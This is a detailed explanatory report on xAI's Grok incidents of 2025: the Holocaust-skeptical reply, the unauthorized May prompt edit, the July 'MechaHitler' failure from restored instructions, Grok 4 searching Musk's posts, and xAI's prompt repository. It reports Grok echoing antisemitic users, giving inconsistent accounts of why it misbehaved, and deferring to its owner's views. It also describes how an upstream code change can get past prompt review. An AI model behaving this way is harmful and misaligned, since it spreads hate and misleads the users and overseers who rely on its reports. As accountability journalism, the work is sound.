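On Thursday a user asked Grok how many Jews the Nazis had killed. Grok replied that "mainstream sources" often give a figure of about 6 million, according to the response quoted in Futurism (2025). It then said it was skeptical of the figure without primary evidence, because "numbers can be manipulated for political narratives". It also called the scale of the tragedy "undeniable" and condemned the genocide. Primary evidence is abundant, and The Guardian cites Nazi Germany's own reports and records as well as demographic studies. The newspaper also notes that the US State Department's definition of Holocaust denial includes minimizing the number of victims contrary to reliable sources.

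Grok soon told one user that a rogue employee's unauthorized change on May 14 had made it "question mainstream narratives", including the death toll. In another answer, it defended the same reply as "nuanced, not skeptical". These explanations have the same weakness as its accounts of the HBO reply, and by then Grok could also find xAI's statement on X. xAI itself did not connect the reply to the edit. Neither Musk nor xAI responded to The Guardian, and The Decoder noted on May 19 that xAI had not clarified whether the two were related.

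In July 2025, members of Congress from both parties wrote to Musk about antisemitic output from Grok, in a letter that the Office of Senator Hickenlooper published as *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025). They wrote that xAI had blamed the Holocaust comment on an "unauthorized modification", citing the company's May statement, which is about the edit of May 14 and does not mention the Holocaust.

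The Decoder suggested that the reply was a side effect of the edit. If the edited prompt told Grok to distrust mainstream narratives about South Africa, the model might have treated mainstream accounts of the Holocaust the same way. The reply's call for primary evidence resembles the text that Tufekci obtained, which gives this explanation some support.

The timing counts against it. The letter links to the reply, and the number in that link corresponds to a posting time of 7:01 a.m. in California on May 15. That is about fifteen hours after Gizmodo noted the mass deletions, when the replies about South Africa had apparently stopped. The edit was probably no longer live, unless xAI was slow to restore the old prompt everywhere.

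The ordinary prompt could also have produced the reply. The prompt file xAI posted for the bot the next day included instructions to be extremely skeptical and not to defer blindly to the mainstream. Nobody outside xAI can confirm that these instructions were in the deployed prompt on Thursday morning. If they were, an approved instruction may have led Grok to doubt the death toll, and undoing the unauthorized edit would not have fixed that.

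The Guardian found that by Sunday Grok was again answering that the figure of 6 million rested on "extensive historical evidence". xAI may have changed something else in the meantime, or the first user may have received an unusual answer by chance, since a language model can respond differently to the same question. None of the reports describes anyone asking Grok this question repeatedly soon after the doubtful reply.

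## xAI's explanation of the May edit and the question of who made it

xAI published its explanation on the evening of Thursday, May 15, in a post from the company's account on X. It had ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, as Platformer noted. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) carries a time stamp of 4:50 a.m. UTC on May 16, which was 9:50 p.m. on Thursday in California, so the post probably appeared within 43 hours of the edit. The time difference is also why some outlets date it to Friday.

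### The statement

xAI's post, which VentureBeat reproduces in full, begins by reporting that "an unauthorized modification was made" to the reply bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. The passive wording leaves out who made the change. Gizmodo noticed this and wrote that xAI strongly hinted at someone inside the company without using the language one would expect about an employee. The word "employees" appears in the post only once, in a promise about future edits.

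xAI said the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". Its post did not name the topic or mention South Africa or white genocide. xAI also did not mention that people had received this response after asking about baseball or a puppy, so its description leaves unclear whether the off-topic replies were part of the instruction or an accident.

xAI then said that the change "violated xAI's internal policies and core values". These are separate complaints. A breach of policy could be purely procedural, while a breach of values has to do with the content of the line. xAI cited no particular policy, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company would have allowed the same text if a reviewer had approved it. Its remedies all concern procedure and monitoring. None of them bars xAI from putting a political opinion into the prompt after a proper review, and in July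 the company's own approved edits caused a worse failure.

xAI also said it had already "conducted a thorough investigation". If its systems keep good records, finding out whose login saved the text could take minutes, but working out why that person did it and who else knew normally takes longer than two days. xAI released no findings beyond the post and mentioned no outside investigator.

xAI said that its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented in this incident". That could mean that someone saved text directly to the production configuration, used a permission meant for emergencies, or got a colleague to approve the change without reading it. It could also mean that a manager told an engineer to skip the review.

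Bloomberg Law reported that xAI had reversed the change, and The Decoder reported that the company had restored the earlier prompt. A rollback is very likely, since Grok went back to normal, but the version of xAI's post that VentureBeat reproduced does not mention one.

### The three pledges

xAI promised three measures:

1. "Starting now, we are publishing our Grok system prompts openly on GitHub." The public would be able to review them and "give feedback to every prompt change".
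2. The company would introduce "additional checks and measures" so that its staff "can't modify the prompt without review".
3. It was setting up "a 24/7 monitoring team" for incidents with Grok's answers "not caught by automated systems", in order to "respond faster if all other measures fail".

xAI began publishing its prompts at once, and the Associated Press story in Newsday quotes instructions that were on GitHub that same Thursday. The pledge covers only prompts, and The Decoder pointed out that a company can steer a chatbot by other means, such as fine-tuning. When xAI was urged to be open about those methods too, Babuschkin replied "Good point", but xAI made no promise about them in its statement.

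The pledge on review had no starting date and no detail. The word "can't" implies a technical barrier, which would be stronger than the rule that had evidently not been enough. But xAI did not explain whether "xAI employees" included Musk, who owned the company. A barrier that stopped every engineer but not Musk would still be an improvement, though it would not address the main worry of many critics, that Musk could have the prompt changed without review.

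By promising to respond faster, xAI implied that it had been slow. People on duty overnight could have spotted the replies hours before Toler did. Gizmodo objected that the talk of automated systems made the episode sound like an automation problem when a person had changed the prompt. The objection is fair, but a monitoring team can catch a bad edit no matter who made it, provided the team has the authority to undo it. xAI did not say whether the team would have that authority or how many people would be on it.

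Platformer welcomed the publication of the prompts, "if the company sticks with it", and called the monitoring team a rare investment by Musk in trust and safety, "assuming xAI actually follows through". The newsletter had some reason for caution, since the same issue cited a TechCrunch report that xAI had just missed its own deadline for publishing a final AI safety framework.

### What xAI withheld

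xAI did not disclose the editor's name or role, the wording of the edit, how the person got around review, or the motive. It also did not say when it noticed the problem or when it restored the old prompt. CNN asked whether xAI had suspended or fired anyone and whether it planned to identify the person, but had received no answer when it published. PC Gamer (2025) also noted that xAI had not said whether it had disciplined anyone, and advised readers not to expect an answer.

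An employer can reasonably withhold a junior engineer's name while millions of people are angry about something that engineer did. But the wording of the edit would not have identified anyone, and the times of detection and rollback would have revealed only how quickly the company reacted. xAI could have published the record of the change with the name blacked out, which would have shown the exact text, when it went live and whether the system had recorded an approval. The Associated Press noted that Musk had often criticized rival companies for a lack of transparency about their AI systems, which made xAI's silence before the statement look worse.

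### How the "rogue employee" got into the story

The best-known phrase of the affair, "rogue employee", came from Grok and does not appear in xAI's statement. When a user asked Grok whether it had been put in timeout, the bot answered that "some rogue employee at xAI tweaked my prompts without permission on May 14" and joked that its handlers were "tightening the leash".

CNN opened its story by reporting that xAI had blamed a "rogue employee", but further down it attributed the words to Grok's reply under xAI's post. The Daily Beast's *Musk's xAI Scrambles to Explain Its Chatbot's White Genocide Rants* also credits the claim to the company, and Raw Story puts the phrase in xAI's "official response on X". The Associated Press wrote more cautiously that an employee had made the change, but this is still firmer than the text it was summarizing. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide'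 due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported that Babuschkin had blamed a rogue employee in February, but in the posts that other outlets quote, he described someone who thought the change would help.

The mistake is understandable because xAI runs the @grok account. But Grok was most likely elaborating on xAI's post, which was available to it as text. When CNN asked Grok directly, it blamed the rogue employee again, then gave a different explanation, that recent discussions on X or its training data might have influenced its answers. Grok's version is not evidence of who made the edit, but it did affect the public account. "Rogue employee" implies that the editor was an ordinary member of staff and was defying the people in charge, and xAI had not said whether either was true.

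### An employee, alone or trying to please

The most direct evidence that an employee acted alone is xAI's own statement, and the company had an obvious interest in that conclusion. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers to the political* also states that a staffer added the text "unilaterally", but it gives no separate source for this and may be repeating the company's account. The edit went live when few colleagues would have been at work in California, and it was crude enough to look untested. This fits an employee acting alone, but it also fits a rushed edit made on someone's orders.

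VentureBeat suggested several possible motives, among them a political stunt, a protest by a disgruntled employee and an experiment that went wrong. No evidence supports the protest theory, and xAI would have gained a lot by announcing that it had been sabotaged. A protest could explain the wording "even if the query is unrelated", because making Musk's chatbot rant about one of his favorite subjects under pictures of puppies would have been an effective way to embarrass him.

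Gizmodo considered the more ordinary possibility that employees had seen Grok contradict Musk about the white crosses and "wanted to tilt the AI tool in their boss's favor". The timing fits, since Musk shared the video the day before the edit. There was also a precedent, since Babuschkin had described the February editor as someone reacting to negative posts and trying to help. Later in 2025, prompt changes repeatedly followed Musk's complaints. In June, after Grok had said that right-wing violence in America tended to be deadlier, Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix, and by early July the prompt called for "politically incorrect" answers. Musk had publicly asked for a change in that case, so employees didn't have to guess what he wanted, but the episode does suggest that they were used to treating his displeasure as a reason to edit the prompt.

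The edit evaded review, which is hard to explain if the employee who made it believed that the company would want the line. Colleagues presumably knew Musk's opinions just as well, so the employee had little reason to hide it from them. The employee may have been in a hurry, or may have suspected that reviewers would object to the wording even if they shared the aim.

Access logs that tied the edit to an employee's account would be consistent with both versions, which differ only in the person's reasons. An investigator would need messages from the time or an explanation from the person who made the edit to determine those reasons. To establish that the person acted alone, the investigator would also have to check that nobody had asked for the change.

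### The suspicion that Musk was behind it

Many people immediately suspected Musk. In *Has Grok lost its mind and mind-melded with its owner?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus recalled his February warning that Musk would manipulate Grok to manipulate people's thoughts. Marcus wrote that if Musk had failed to make Grok do what he wanted then, "he has presumably continued to try". He also acknowledged that he was unsure whether the biased Grok answer that had prompted the warning was genuine. After xAI's statement, Nitish Pahwa wrote in Slate, as quoted by Raw Story, that the explanation "feels a little too tidy" given Musk's history of similar rhetoric.

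Golbeck told the Associated Press that whoever runs such algorithms can very easily manipulate "the version of truth that they're giving". Paul Graham suspected a recent patch but hoped he was wrong, because it would be "really bad" if the people who controlled widely used AIs were editorializing on the fly. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI and a rival of Musk's, mocked the affair, saying he was "sure xAI will provide a full and transparent explanation soon" and then imitating the malfunctioning bot (Fortune, 2025).

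Musk had a clear motive. He had been promoting the claim for months, and Grok had just corrected him in front of a very large audience. Platformer reported that he posted about white South Africans several more times afterward. He also had a record of interfering with his products. Gizmodo recalled a 2023 Platformer story in which President Biden's post about the Super Bowl got 29 million impressions and Musk's got only 9 million. Musk flew back to Twitter's San Francisco headquarters and demanded changes to the algorithm, after which users saw a flood of his posts. Gizmodo guessed that something similar had happened to Grok but said it had no proof Musk was involved.

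The hour of the edit doesn't show who made it. People joked that 3:15 a.m. in California pointed to Musk, who posts at all hours, but he was traveling in the Middle East with Trump. It was 1:15 p.m. in Qatar, and an account that tracks his plane recorded a landing in Doha around that time. He or anyone else could have ordered the edit by phone from anywhere.

Marlow Stern of Rolling Stone asked Grok about the theory that Musk was behind the edit. Grok replied that this was doubtful, because if Musk wanted to change its prompts "he wouldn't need to sneak around like some intern". Grok had no access to information about who made the edit, but the argument is worth considering because Musk has changed Grok openly. Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) describes a user asking the bot to name the greatest threat to Western civilization. Grok answered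 "misinformation and disinformation", Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and the new answer was "low fertility rates". The episode shows that Musk did not always need secrecy, but also that he was willing to intervene over a single answer, which makes the suspicion about May more plausible. He might also have ordered the May edit without hiding it, and xAI might have called it "unauthorized" only after it went wrong.

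Much of xAI's statement could be accurate even if Musk had told an engineer to add the line and skip the review, since the process would still have been circumvented and the policy broken. But "unauthorized" would be seriously misleading, and the engineer, the investigators and anyone else who saw the records would probably know it. As of December 2026, none of them has publicly said so, and no disclosure has identified the editor. This is only slight evidence against Musk's involvement, because speaking out could be very risky for an employee. Some former staff have come forward about other matters. In June 2026, Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reported a lawsuit by Devin Kim, an engineer who claims that xAI failed to prioritize safety while developing Grok and dismissed him in September 2025 before a planned presentation to its leaders.

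A message from Musk asking for the change would confirm the suspicion, as would an edit from his own account or credible testimony from the person who carried out the order. Clearing him would be harder, because even if a log showed an employee's login, he could have given the order by phone. An outsider would have to examine the editor's communications and interview the people involved.

xAI has not specifically denied it. In February, Babuschkin wrote that Musk was not involved at any point. The May statement does not mention him, and none of the coverage quotes a denial from the company or from Musk, who had not commented when Platformer went to press. xAI may have thought that "unauthorized" covered the point. On the public evidence, an employee trying to help is the likeliest explanation, mainly because of February, but xAI's own account is the only support for that precedent.

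### The two attributions compared

xAI traced the trouble to an individual both times, although in May it did so only by implication. In February, Babuschkin answered critics under his own name and gave the person a past employer and a motive. He announced no new safeguards and thought the system was working as it should. In May, an unsigned company post said nothing about the person but included three promises. xAI had become more guarded about who was responsible and more willing to admit that its procedures needed work.

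The two accounts also describe different failures. Babuschkin complained that an employee made the change without asking anyone, which suggests a missing check, although The Decoder reported that reviewers had also overlooked the change. In May, xAI said that a review process existed and that someone had circumvented it. A company can fix a missing check by adding one, and can address careless reviewing by having reviewers test what they approve. Preventing evasion requires a system that blocks unreviewed edits.

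xAI did not say when its "existing" process began. If the process was already in place in February, it failed twice in three months, in two different ways. If xAI introduced it in response to February, someone evaded it within twelve weeks. Either way, the company was still promising in May to make unreviewed edits impossible.

Both edits favored Musk, which is hard to explain as coincidence if unrelated people made them on a whim. Two cases are a small sample, and other edits may have gone unnoticed, but the shared direction suggests a common influence. This influence could have been an instruction from Musk or just the staff's knowledge of what he liked to read.

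## July 2025: approved edits, then old instructions restored by a code change

xAI's promises of May 15 got their first serious test seven weeks later, when two changes reached the @grok reply bot within days of each other. The first was a set of approved edits, which xAI published itself. The second was a software update that, by xAI's account, accidentally brought back instructions it had retired. During the 16 hours that the update was live, the bot praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

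### The approved edits

On Friday, July 4, Musk wrote on X that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly" and that users "should notice a difference". He had been promising an overhaul since June, when he asked people on X to suggest "divisive facts" for training that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true". The suggestions included Holocaust denial, according to Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025). *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) lists others, such as the claim that Michelle Obama is a man. It is unclear whether xAI trained on any of them.

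xAI added new lines to the prompts on GitHub at 7:01 p.m. New York time on Sunday, The Verge reported in *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’*. For questions about current events, subjective claims or statistics, Grok was to look for sources representing all parties and "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". Its answers should also "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as they were well substantiated.

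*Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that Lucas Hansen, a cofounder of the nonprofit CivAI, considered the July line more aggressive than the previous text. The spring prompt had instructed Grok not to defer blindly to the mainstream media, which still allowed it to conclude that a newspaper was right. The July line instructed it to assume that opinion in the media was biased.

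In February, xAI had disowned a line that told Grok which sources to disregard, saying it was contrary to the company's values. The July line was milder because it named nobody and did not ask Grok to ignore anything, but it covered media opinion on every subject. The next words were "No need to repeat this to the user", so readers of a reply would not learn that Grok had discounted some of its sources unless they checked GitHub.

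Users soon noticed partisan answers. *No, Grok, No*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces an exchange in which Grok said that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental", citing the conservative Heritage Foundation, and that electing more Republicans was not inherently bad. According to The Decoder, the New York Times later found that Grok's answers had shifted to the right on more than half of its test questions. But Grok did not reliably side with Trump and Musk. That same weekend it said that their cuts to the weather services had contributed to deaths in the Texas floods.

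### The replies of July 8

On Tuesday morning, someone posted a screenshot of a TikTok video showing a woman in military fatigues. Another user asked Grok, "Who is this lady?" Mediaite's *Elon Musk’s Grok Gets Extremely Anti-Semitic After Latest Update* quotes the answer. Grok named her as Cindy Steinberg, accused her of celebrating the deaths of white children in the floods, and added "and that surname? Every damn time, as they say," repeating an antisemitic meme.

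The identification was apparently wrong as well. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) found what looked like the same video on TikTok from as early as 2021. An account in Steinberg's name apparently posted the comments about the floods, according to WIRED's *Grok Is Spewing Antisemitic Garbage on X* (2025). But the journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Mowshowitz quotes, called it a troll account with stolen and AI-generated photos.

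When users asked what Grok had meant, it repeated stereotypes about Jews. One user asked which historical figure could best deal with "this problem", and Grok named Hitler and described the methods of the Holocaust as effective. Neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust, and others got it to write violent rape narratives. Poland planned to report xAI to the European Commission, and Turkey blocked some access to Grok.

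### A change upstream of the prompt

xAI explained the failure in a thread on X late on Friday, July 11. It began with an apology for "the horrific behavior that many experienced", which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) called rare. *groks instructies*, a personal website, preserves nearly all of the thread. xAI traced the failure to "an update to a code path upstream of the @grok bot", which went live at about 11 p.m. on Monday, July 7, in California. The company disabled the bot at 3:13 p.m. the next day.

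A code path is a route through a program, and "upstream" means earlier on that route. In simplified form, a request to the bot passes through these stages:

reviewed prompt file → code that assembles the text → model → reply on X

The code that fills in the template can also add instructions after it reads the reviewed prompt, and these unreviewed instructions can influence the answer as much as the reviewed ones.

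xAI said that the update appended "deprecated" instructions, meaning text that its engineers had taken out of use but evidently not deleted. It did not publish the code or explain how the update brought them back. Nor did it say exactly where they entered. The thread describes them as affecting how the bot interpreted users' posts, which might mean the separate step that produces the "post analysis", where Colin Fraser had suspected the May instruction was. But several of the lines deal with the reply itself. One bans links, for example, and another asks Grok to answer in the language of the post. More likely, then, they reached the model when it wrote the reply.

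xAI's July account was much more detailed than the one it gave in May. It included the text of the instructions and the times of events, and it did not blame an employee. xAI did not call the update unauthorized, so by its account the failure could happen without anyone breaking a rule.

### How the old lines made Grok echo its users

xAI disclosed eleven restored lines. Some were harmless, such as a rule against promising users that Grok would take some action. Another described Grok as "maximally based", internet slang for saying what one thinks no matter who objects. The line about not deferring blindly to the mainstream media also appears in the prompt that xAI had published in May.

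xAI ran ablations, experiments that remove parts of the text, and then blamed three lines. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and "Reflect that in your response." The third began "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging" and told Grok not to repeat information already in the post.

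Suppose football fans are insulting a referee in a thread on X, and one of them asks Grok who he is. An ordinary answer would give his name and career. Under the restored lines, Grok should match the fans' tone, so it insults him too. It should also be engaging without repeating what they have said, which it can do most easily by finding a new insult. When the next user replies to that insult, Grok has an angrier thread to match.

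In a thread full of antisemites, the same instructions would lead Grok to write an antisemitic reply. According to xAI, they made the bot reinforce users' leanings, "including any hate speech in the same X thread", when it should have refused. The ban on repetition, combined with the instruction to write an engaging reply, would naturally push Grok to go further than its users, though xAI did not say that this happened.

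Another line, which xAI did not blame, told Grok to mention any news or backstory related to the post and may also have contributed. The screenshot of the woman in fatigues had no apparent connection with the Texas floods, yet Grok brought them up when asked who she was.

### Competing explanations

xAI wrote that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model" and that no other Grok service had the problem. Mowshowitz's post of July 9 supports the second point, since by all the reports he had seen, the private version of Grok had not gone wrong. The restored lines also fit the bot's behavior well. But only xAI ran the ablations, and it released no figures from them.

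Critics blamed the approved edits. Axios reported that Aaron Reichlin-Melnick of the American Immigration Council wrote that the prompts Musk had put in a few days earlier "turned it into an antisemitism machine". He also pointed out that Grok had used the phrase "every damn time" hundreds of times. If many of those uses came before Monday night, they would seriously undermine xAI's explanation, but Axios gives no dates for them.

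xAI itself deleted the "politically incorrect" line on Tuesday. It may have suspected the line or simply removed it as a precaution. Many people took the deletion as a confession, and the wording made the confusion worse, because the approved edits encouraged "politically incorrect" claims while the restored lines talked about offending the "politically correct". The Verge, in *xAI explains the Grok Nazi meltdown*, pointed out that these were separate sets of instructions.

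The critics' best evidence is an exchange from the weekend. A user asked whether a particular group was putting subversive themes into Hollywood films, and Grok answered yes, naming Jewish executives. Axios dates the exchange to July 5 and WIRED to July 6, so an update made on Monday night cannot have caused it. The approved lines are not an obvious cause either, because The Verge places the exchange before xAI posted them on GitHub. They could have caused it only if they were already in the deployed prompt. Musk's announcement on Friday may also have referred to other changes that xAI did not publish.

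Several observers doubted that the "politically incorrect" line could do so much damage. Solomon Messing, a New York University researcher who used to work at Twitter, said in Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* that a change in training was more likely. Mowshowitz was very confident that adding the line to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would have caused nothing similar. He quotes Wyatt Walls, who had exposed the February edit, as saying that a much larger prompt change two days earlier removed instructions to be cautious about posts on X and search results. That could help explain why Grok took a troll account at face value.

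These doubts are a strong objection to the critics but a weaker one to xAI, because all three men commented before the company disclosed the restored lines. In *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?*, Max Read raises a more general problem, that editing a prompt is usually not enough to change a chatbot's whole personality. He thought new training data had probably played a part. The model must have learned antisemitic language somewhere, and xAI's account does not explain why it used that language so readily. Still, the replies in May had shown that a short instruction could greatly change what this bot said.

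The approved and restored lines may also have caused the failure together. The bot probably received both on Tuesday morning. If the failure required both, removing either set would have stopped it, so an experiment that removed only the restored lines would have made them look like the sole cause. xAI did not say whether the approved lines were present in its tests, or what happened when it removed them.

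On Wednesday Musk shifted some of the blame to users, writing that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated". This partly agrees with xAI's account, since an instruction to match the tone of a thread makes a bot easier to manipulate, and many users were plainly trying to manipulate it. But the question "Who is this lady?" was not an attempt to bait it. Engadget's *Grok sure seems antisemitic after its recent update* reports that Grok also began bringing up Steinberg in other posts unprompted, but its example is the post about Hitler, which NPR describes as an answer to a leading question. Mowshowitz adds that messages to Grok can contain invisible instructions, so even a screenshot of a harmless question may not show everything the bot received. Messing thought manipulation explained some of the replies but not all.

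On July 12, hours after xAI's thread, Musk gave a different explanation. In a post that Maginative (2025) reproduces, he complained that it was surprisingly hard to avoid both extreme "woke" answers and MechaHitler. He wrote that he had spent several hours working on the problem with the system prompt, but "there is too much garbage coming in at the ...". The foundation model is the underlying language model, which xAI had just said was not at fault. Musk may have been writing about Grok's politics in general rather than the cause of Tuesday's failure, but the post suggests that the company's owner worked on the prompt himself. He did not say whether any of his changes went live or whether anyone reviewed them.

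The restored lines are the most likely cause of Grok's sudden deterioration on July 8, because they fit both its timing and the way Grok echoed its users. They cannot explain the previous weekend's replies, and nobody outside xAI can tell how much the approved edits contributed. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that the prompt xAI published after its apology still encouraged politically incorrect claims, as the approved edits had, but now only if they rested on "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims". The prompt also instructed Grok to assume bias in posts by X users as well as in the media, which at least addressed Grok's trust in trolls.

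### The three pledges

xAI kept its promise of publication for the approved edits. Journalists could quote the new lines within a day, and Hansen could compare them with the old ones. The practice also lasted. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) credited xAI with regularly releasing Grok's prompts, while it found no such openness at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. But publication gave no warning of the worse failure, since the line about offending the politically correct was missing from the published history, as Willison noted.

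In May, xAI had also invited feedback on every change, and it received a lot. On July 7, The Verge reported on both the new lines and the reply about Jewish executives. xAI did not immediately respond to The Verge's request for comment. It did not delete the "politically incorrect" line until July 8, when the bot was already praising Hitler.

xAI's pledge that employees would be unable to change the prompt without review is harder to judge. Nothing suggests that anyone evaded review to make the edits over the July 4 weekend. If reviewers approved them, the new control worked as described but did not stop a contentious policy, because the company wanted that policy.

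The upstream update could have restored the old instructions without changing the prompt file. In a hypothetical case, the old instructions sit in a second file that the service stopped using in the spring, and a condition in the code decides whether to load it. An engineer changes that condition while fixing something else. A colleague reviews the change and sees one altered line of code that doesn't mention politics or tone. Once the update is live, the software starts appending the old text to every request. The prompt file's history shows no edit, and a lock against unauthorized changes to that file doesn't help because the file hasn't changed. An insider could deliberately use the same method to avoid prompt review.

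xAI says it tests the bot end to end before releasing changes. By its description, this includes red-teaming, or deliberate attempts to provoke bad behavior, and trials of the prompt against the range of personas found on X. It did not say whether the upstream update went through these tests. If it did, they missed a fault that users ran into within hours. If it did not, xAI was treating a change that altered the bot's instructions as ordinary code. Afterward, xAI deleted the old lines and simulated the threads that had triggered the replies. It also added "pre-release processes" that it did not describe.

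Monitoring was the clearest failure. xAI had promised a team on duty around the clock so that it could respond faster, yet the July update was live for 16 hours, compared with roughly 12 for the May edit. The company says it noticed the bad replies "on the morning of July 8", which would be between one and thirteen hours after the update. It then left the bot running for at least three more hours. xAI could have switched the bot off before finding the cause, which may well have taken that long. When it did switch the bot off, it cited "increased abusive usage" by the public.

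xAI's thread says that technical staff monitor the bot and that feedback from users is "a significant help". It does not mention the team promised in May. It is therefore unclear whether xAI ever set the team up, or whether the team saw the replies and lacked the authority to act.

Automated checks also failed or did not exist. The May statement had mentioned automated systems that catch incidents with Grok's answers. On Tuesday evening, xAI announced that it had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", which suggests that no effective filter was in place earlier. Messing said that, at the very least, he would have had a hate speech detector screening the model's output. Such a detector could work regardless of where a bad instruction came from.

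### Grok 4 and Musk's posts

xAI launched Grok 4 on Wednesday evening, July 9, about a day after disabling the bot. By Thursday, users had found that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinion before giving its own. Jeremy Howard, an Australian entrepreneur and researcher, asked whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine and demanded a one-word answer. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, describes getting the same behavior on the first attempt. Grok had searched X for posts by Musk that mentioned Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas.

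AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) confirmed this with the question "Should we colonize Mars?" Grok checked Musk's latest posts and presented his opinion as its main answer. In most of AFP's tests, it did not cite him. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), Grok consulted a range of sources and drew up tables of arguments when users asked whom "one" should support instead of whom Grok itself supported.

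The system prompt did not tell Grok to consult Musk. Willison's best guess was that Grok turned to Musk's views when asked for an opinion because it could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner. xAI similarly said that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, then searched for the company's or Musk's to align itself with them. If that is right, Grok could favor its owner without anyone instructing it to, and a record of prompt edits would not show why.

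By July 13, the prompt included a comment saying that this was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and that the model itself would be fixed. Two days later, xAI announced the prompt edit that required "independent analysis". The new line, which Willison quotes, ruled out answers based on the "stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI".

The same announcement addressed a problem left over from the previous week. Grok had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web, found the meme about itself and answered "MechaHitler". The rule against searching for its own identity was meant to stop this. This time xAI described both faults and posted the exact wording of both fixes on GitHub, but it was again responding to problems that users had found after release.

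## Publishing the prompts on GitHub: what outsiders could and could not check

In May 2025, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, along with a changelog, according to TechCrunch's *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’*. GitHub also keeps every saved version of a file, so anyone could follow xAI's edits, provided that the published prompts matched the ones Grok was using.

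### The repository

xAI called the collection grok-prompts. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, an entry on a site that tracks software projects, lists prompts for the Grok 3 app, the @grok reply bot, a research feature called DeepSearch, and Grok Explain, a feature of X. xAI later added a prompt for Grok 4. It also posted short "prefix" prompts, which it inserts when outside developers use Grok through its API, the connection that lets their software send questions to the model.

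The templates are written in Jinja, which uses special marks to enclose optional passages. Readers can't tell whether the prompt for a particular answer included such a passage. Readers can infer a little from the file names. According to Willison, one file that xAI edited in July 2025 had a name ending in "v8", which suggests seven earlier versions.

xAI posted the first files in a single commit. The Verge's *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* gave most prominence to the instruction that Grok be "extremely skeptical". The text about South Africa was missing, and so was everything else that xAI had used before. A commenter in isaacfrond's *X Reveals Grok System Prompt*, a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News, complained that there was "no history of how we got here". If xAI had included the older versions, readers could have checked whether the May edit really told Grok to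 raise white genocide "even if the query is unrelated". The same commenter noticed that xAI had changed nothing in the five days since, and thought that the longer this went on, the harder it would be to believe that the live prompt was standing still too.

xAI updated the published prompts several times in July 2025, while it was publicly fixing Grok. In late October, its GitHub page still dated the latest update September 2. The company posted new versions in November and December. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly comparison of AI developers, lists December 2025 as the last update. The institute collected evidence until June 3, 2026, so xAI had apparently published nothing new for at least five months, though it may have posted newer versions since then. xAI probably kept editing the prompts during those months without publishing the changes, since it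 had changed them repeatedly within two weeks in July 2025, but it could have left them alone.

On GitHub, the public can respond to a change by opening an issue, which is a comment or complaint, or a pull request, which proposes new wording for the owner to accept or reject. In the autumn of 2025, xAI's repository had 46 open issues and 25 open pull requests. These totals show a backlog, but they don't show how often xAI accepted an outsider's wording, because they leave out anything it had already closed. In spring 2026, SourcePulse rated the project's responsiveness as "Inactive" and counted three new issues and no new pull requests in 30 days.

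Judging by the Future of Life Institute's list, the collection never included some of Grok's persona prompts. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* describes a set that a fault in Grok's own website exposed some time after the July failure. It included prompts for a doctor, a therapist and Ani, a romantic anime character. Another prompt begins by giving the model a "WILD voice" and tells it "You are a crazy conspiracist". According to 404 Media, this persona was meant to convince users that conspiracy theories were true.

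### Published text and live text

According to Willison, xAI updated the collection by hand. It is therefore least useful for detecting unauthorized edits. Someone who secretly changes the live prompt has no reason to copy the change to GitHub, so the published file stays the same. An outsider who checks that file after seeing a strange reply will find nothing wrong and may conclude that the prompt wasn't the cause.

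The clearest evidence of a gap in the public files is the line about offending the politically correct, which xAI blamed for the July failure but had never published. If xAI's explanation is right, the gap had already misled Willison, the experienced reader who pointed it out. On July 10, he quoted the approved "politically incorrect" lines from the public files and wrote that they were his best guess for "the root of the problem". Two days later he added a correction, because xAI had blamed different instructions, which no reader of the repository could have known about.

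xAI need not have hidden anything for this to happen, because a company can't publish text that it doesn't know is live. Willison's criticism was of the procedure. He called the manual process "clearly not adequate for the job".

The published prompts also did not clearly explain why Grok began lavishing praise on Musk in November 2025. The Verge's *Grok’s Elon Musk worship is getting weird* reported that xAI had updated the repository three days earlier. The additions included a ban on "snarky one-liners" and an instruction not to base answers on beliefs stated by Musk or xAI, which should, if anything, have reduced the flattery. The deployed prompt may have contained something that the published one did not, but the model could also have picked up the habit in training or failed to follow the new instruction.

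Before the repository existed, The Decoder found that Grok's answers about Musk and Trump stayed softened after the February rollback, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. Grok had also become more cautious about climate change. The Decoder suspected that xAI was fine-tuning the model or adjusting its word probabilities. Neither change would appear in a prompt file, even if xAI published it accurately.

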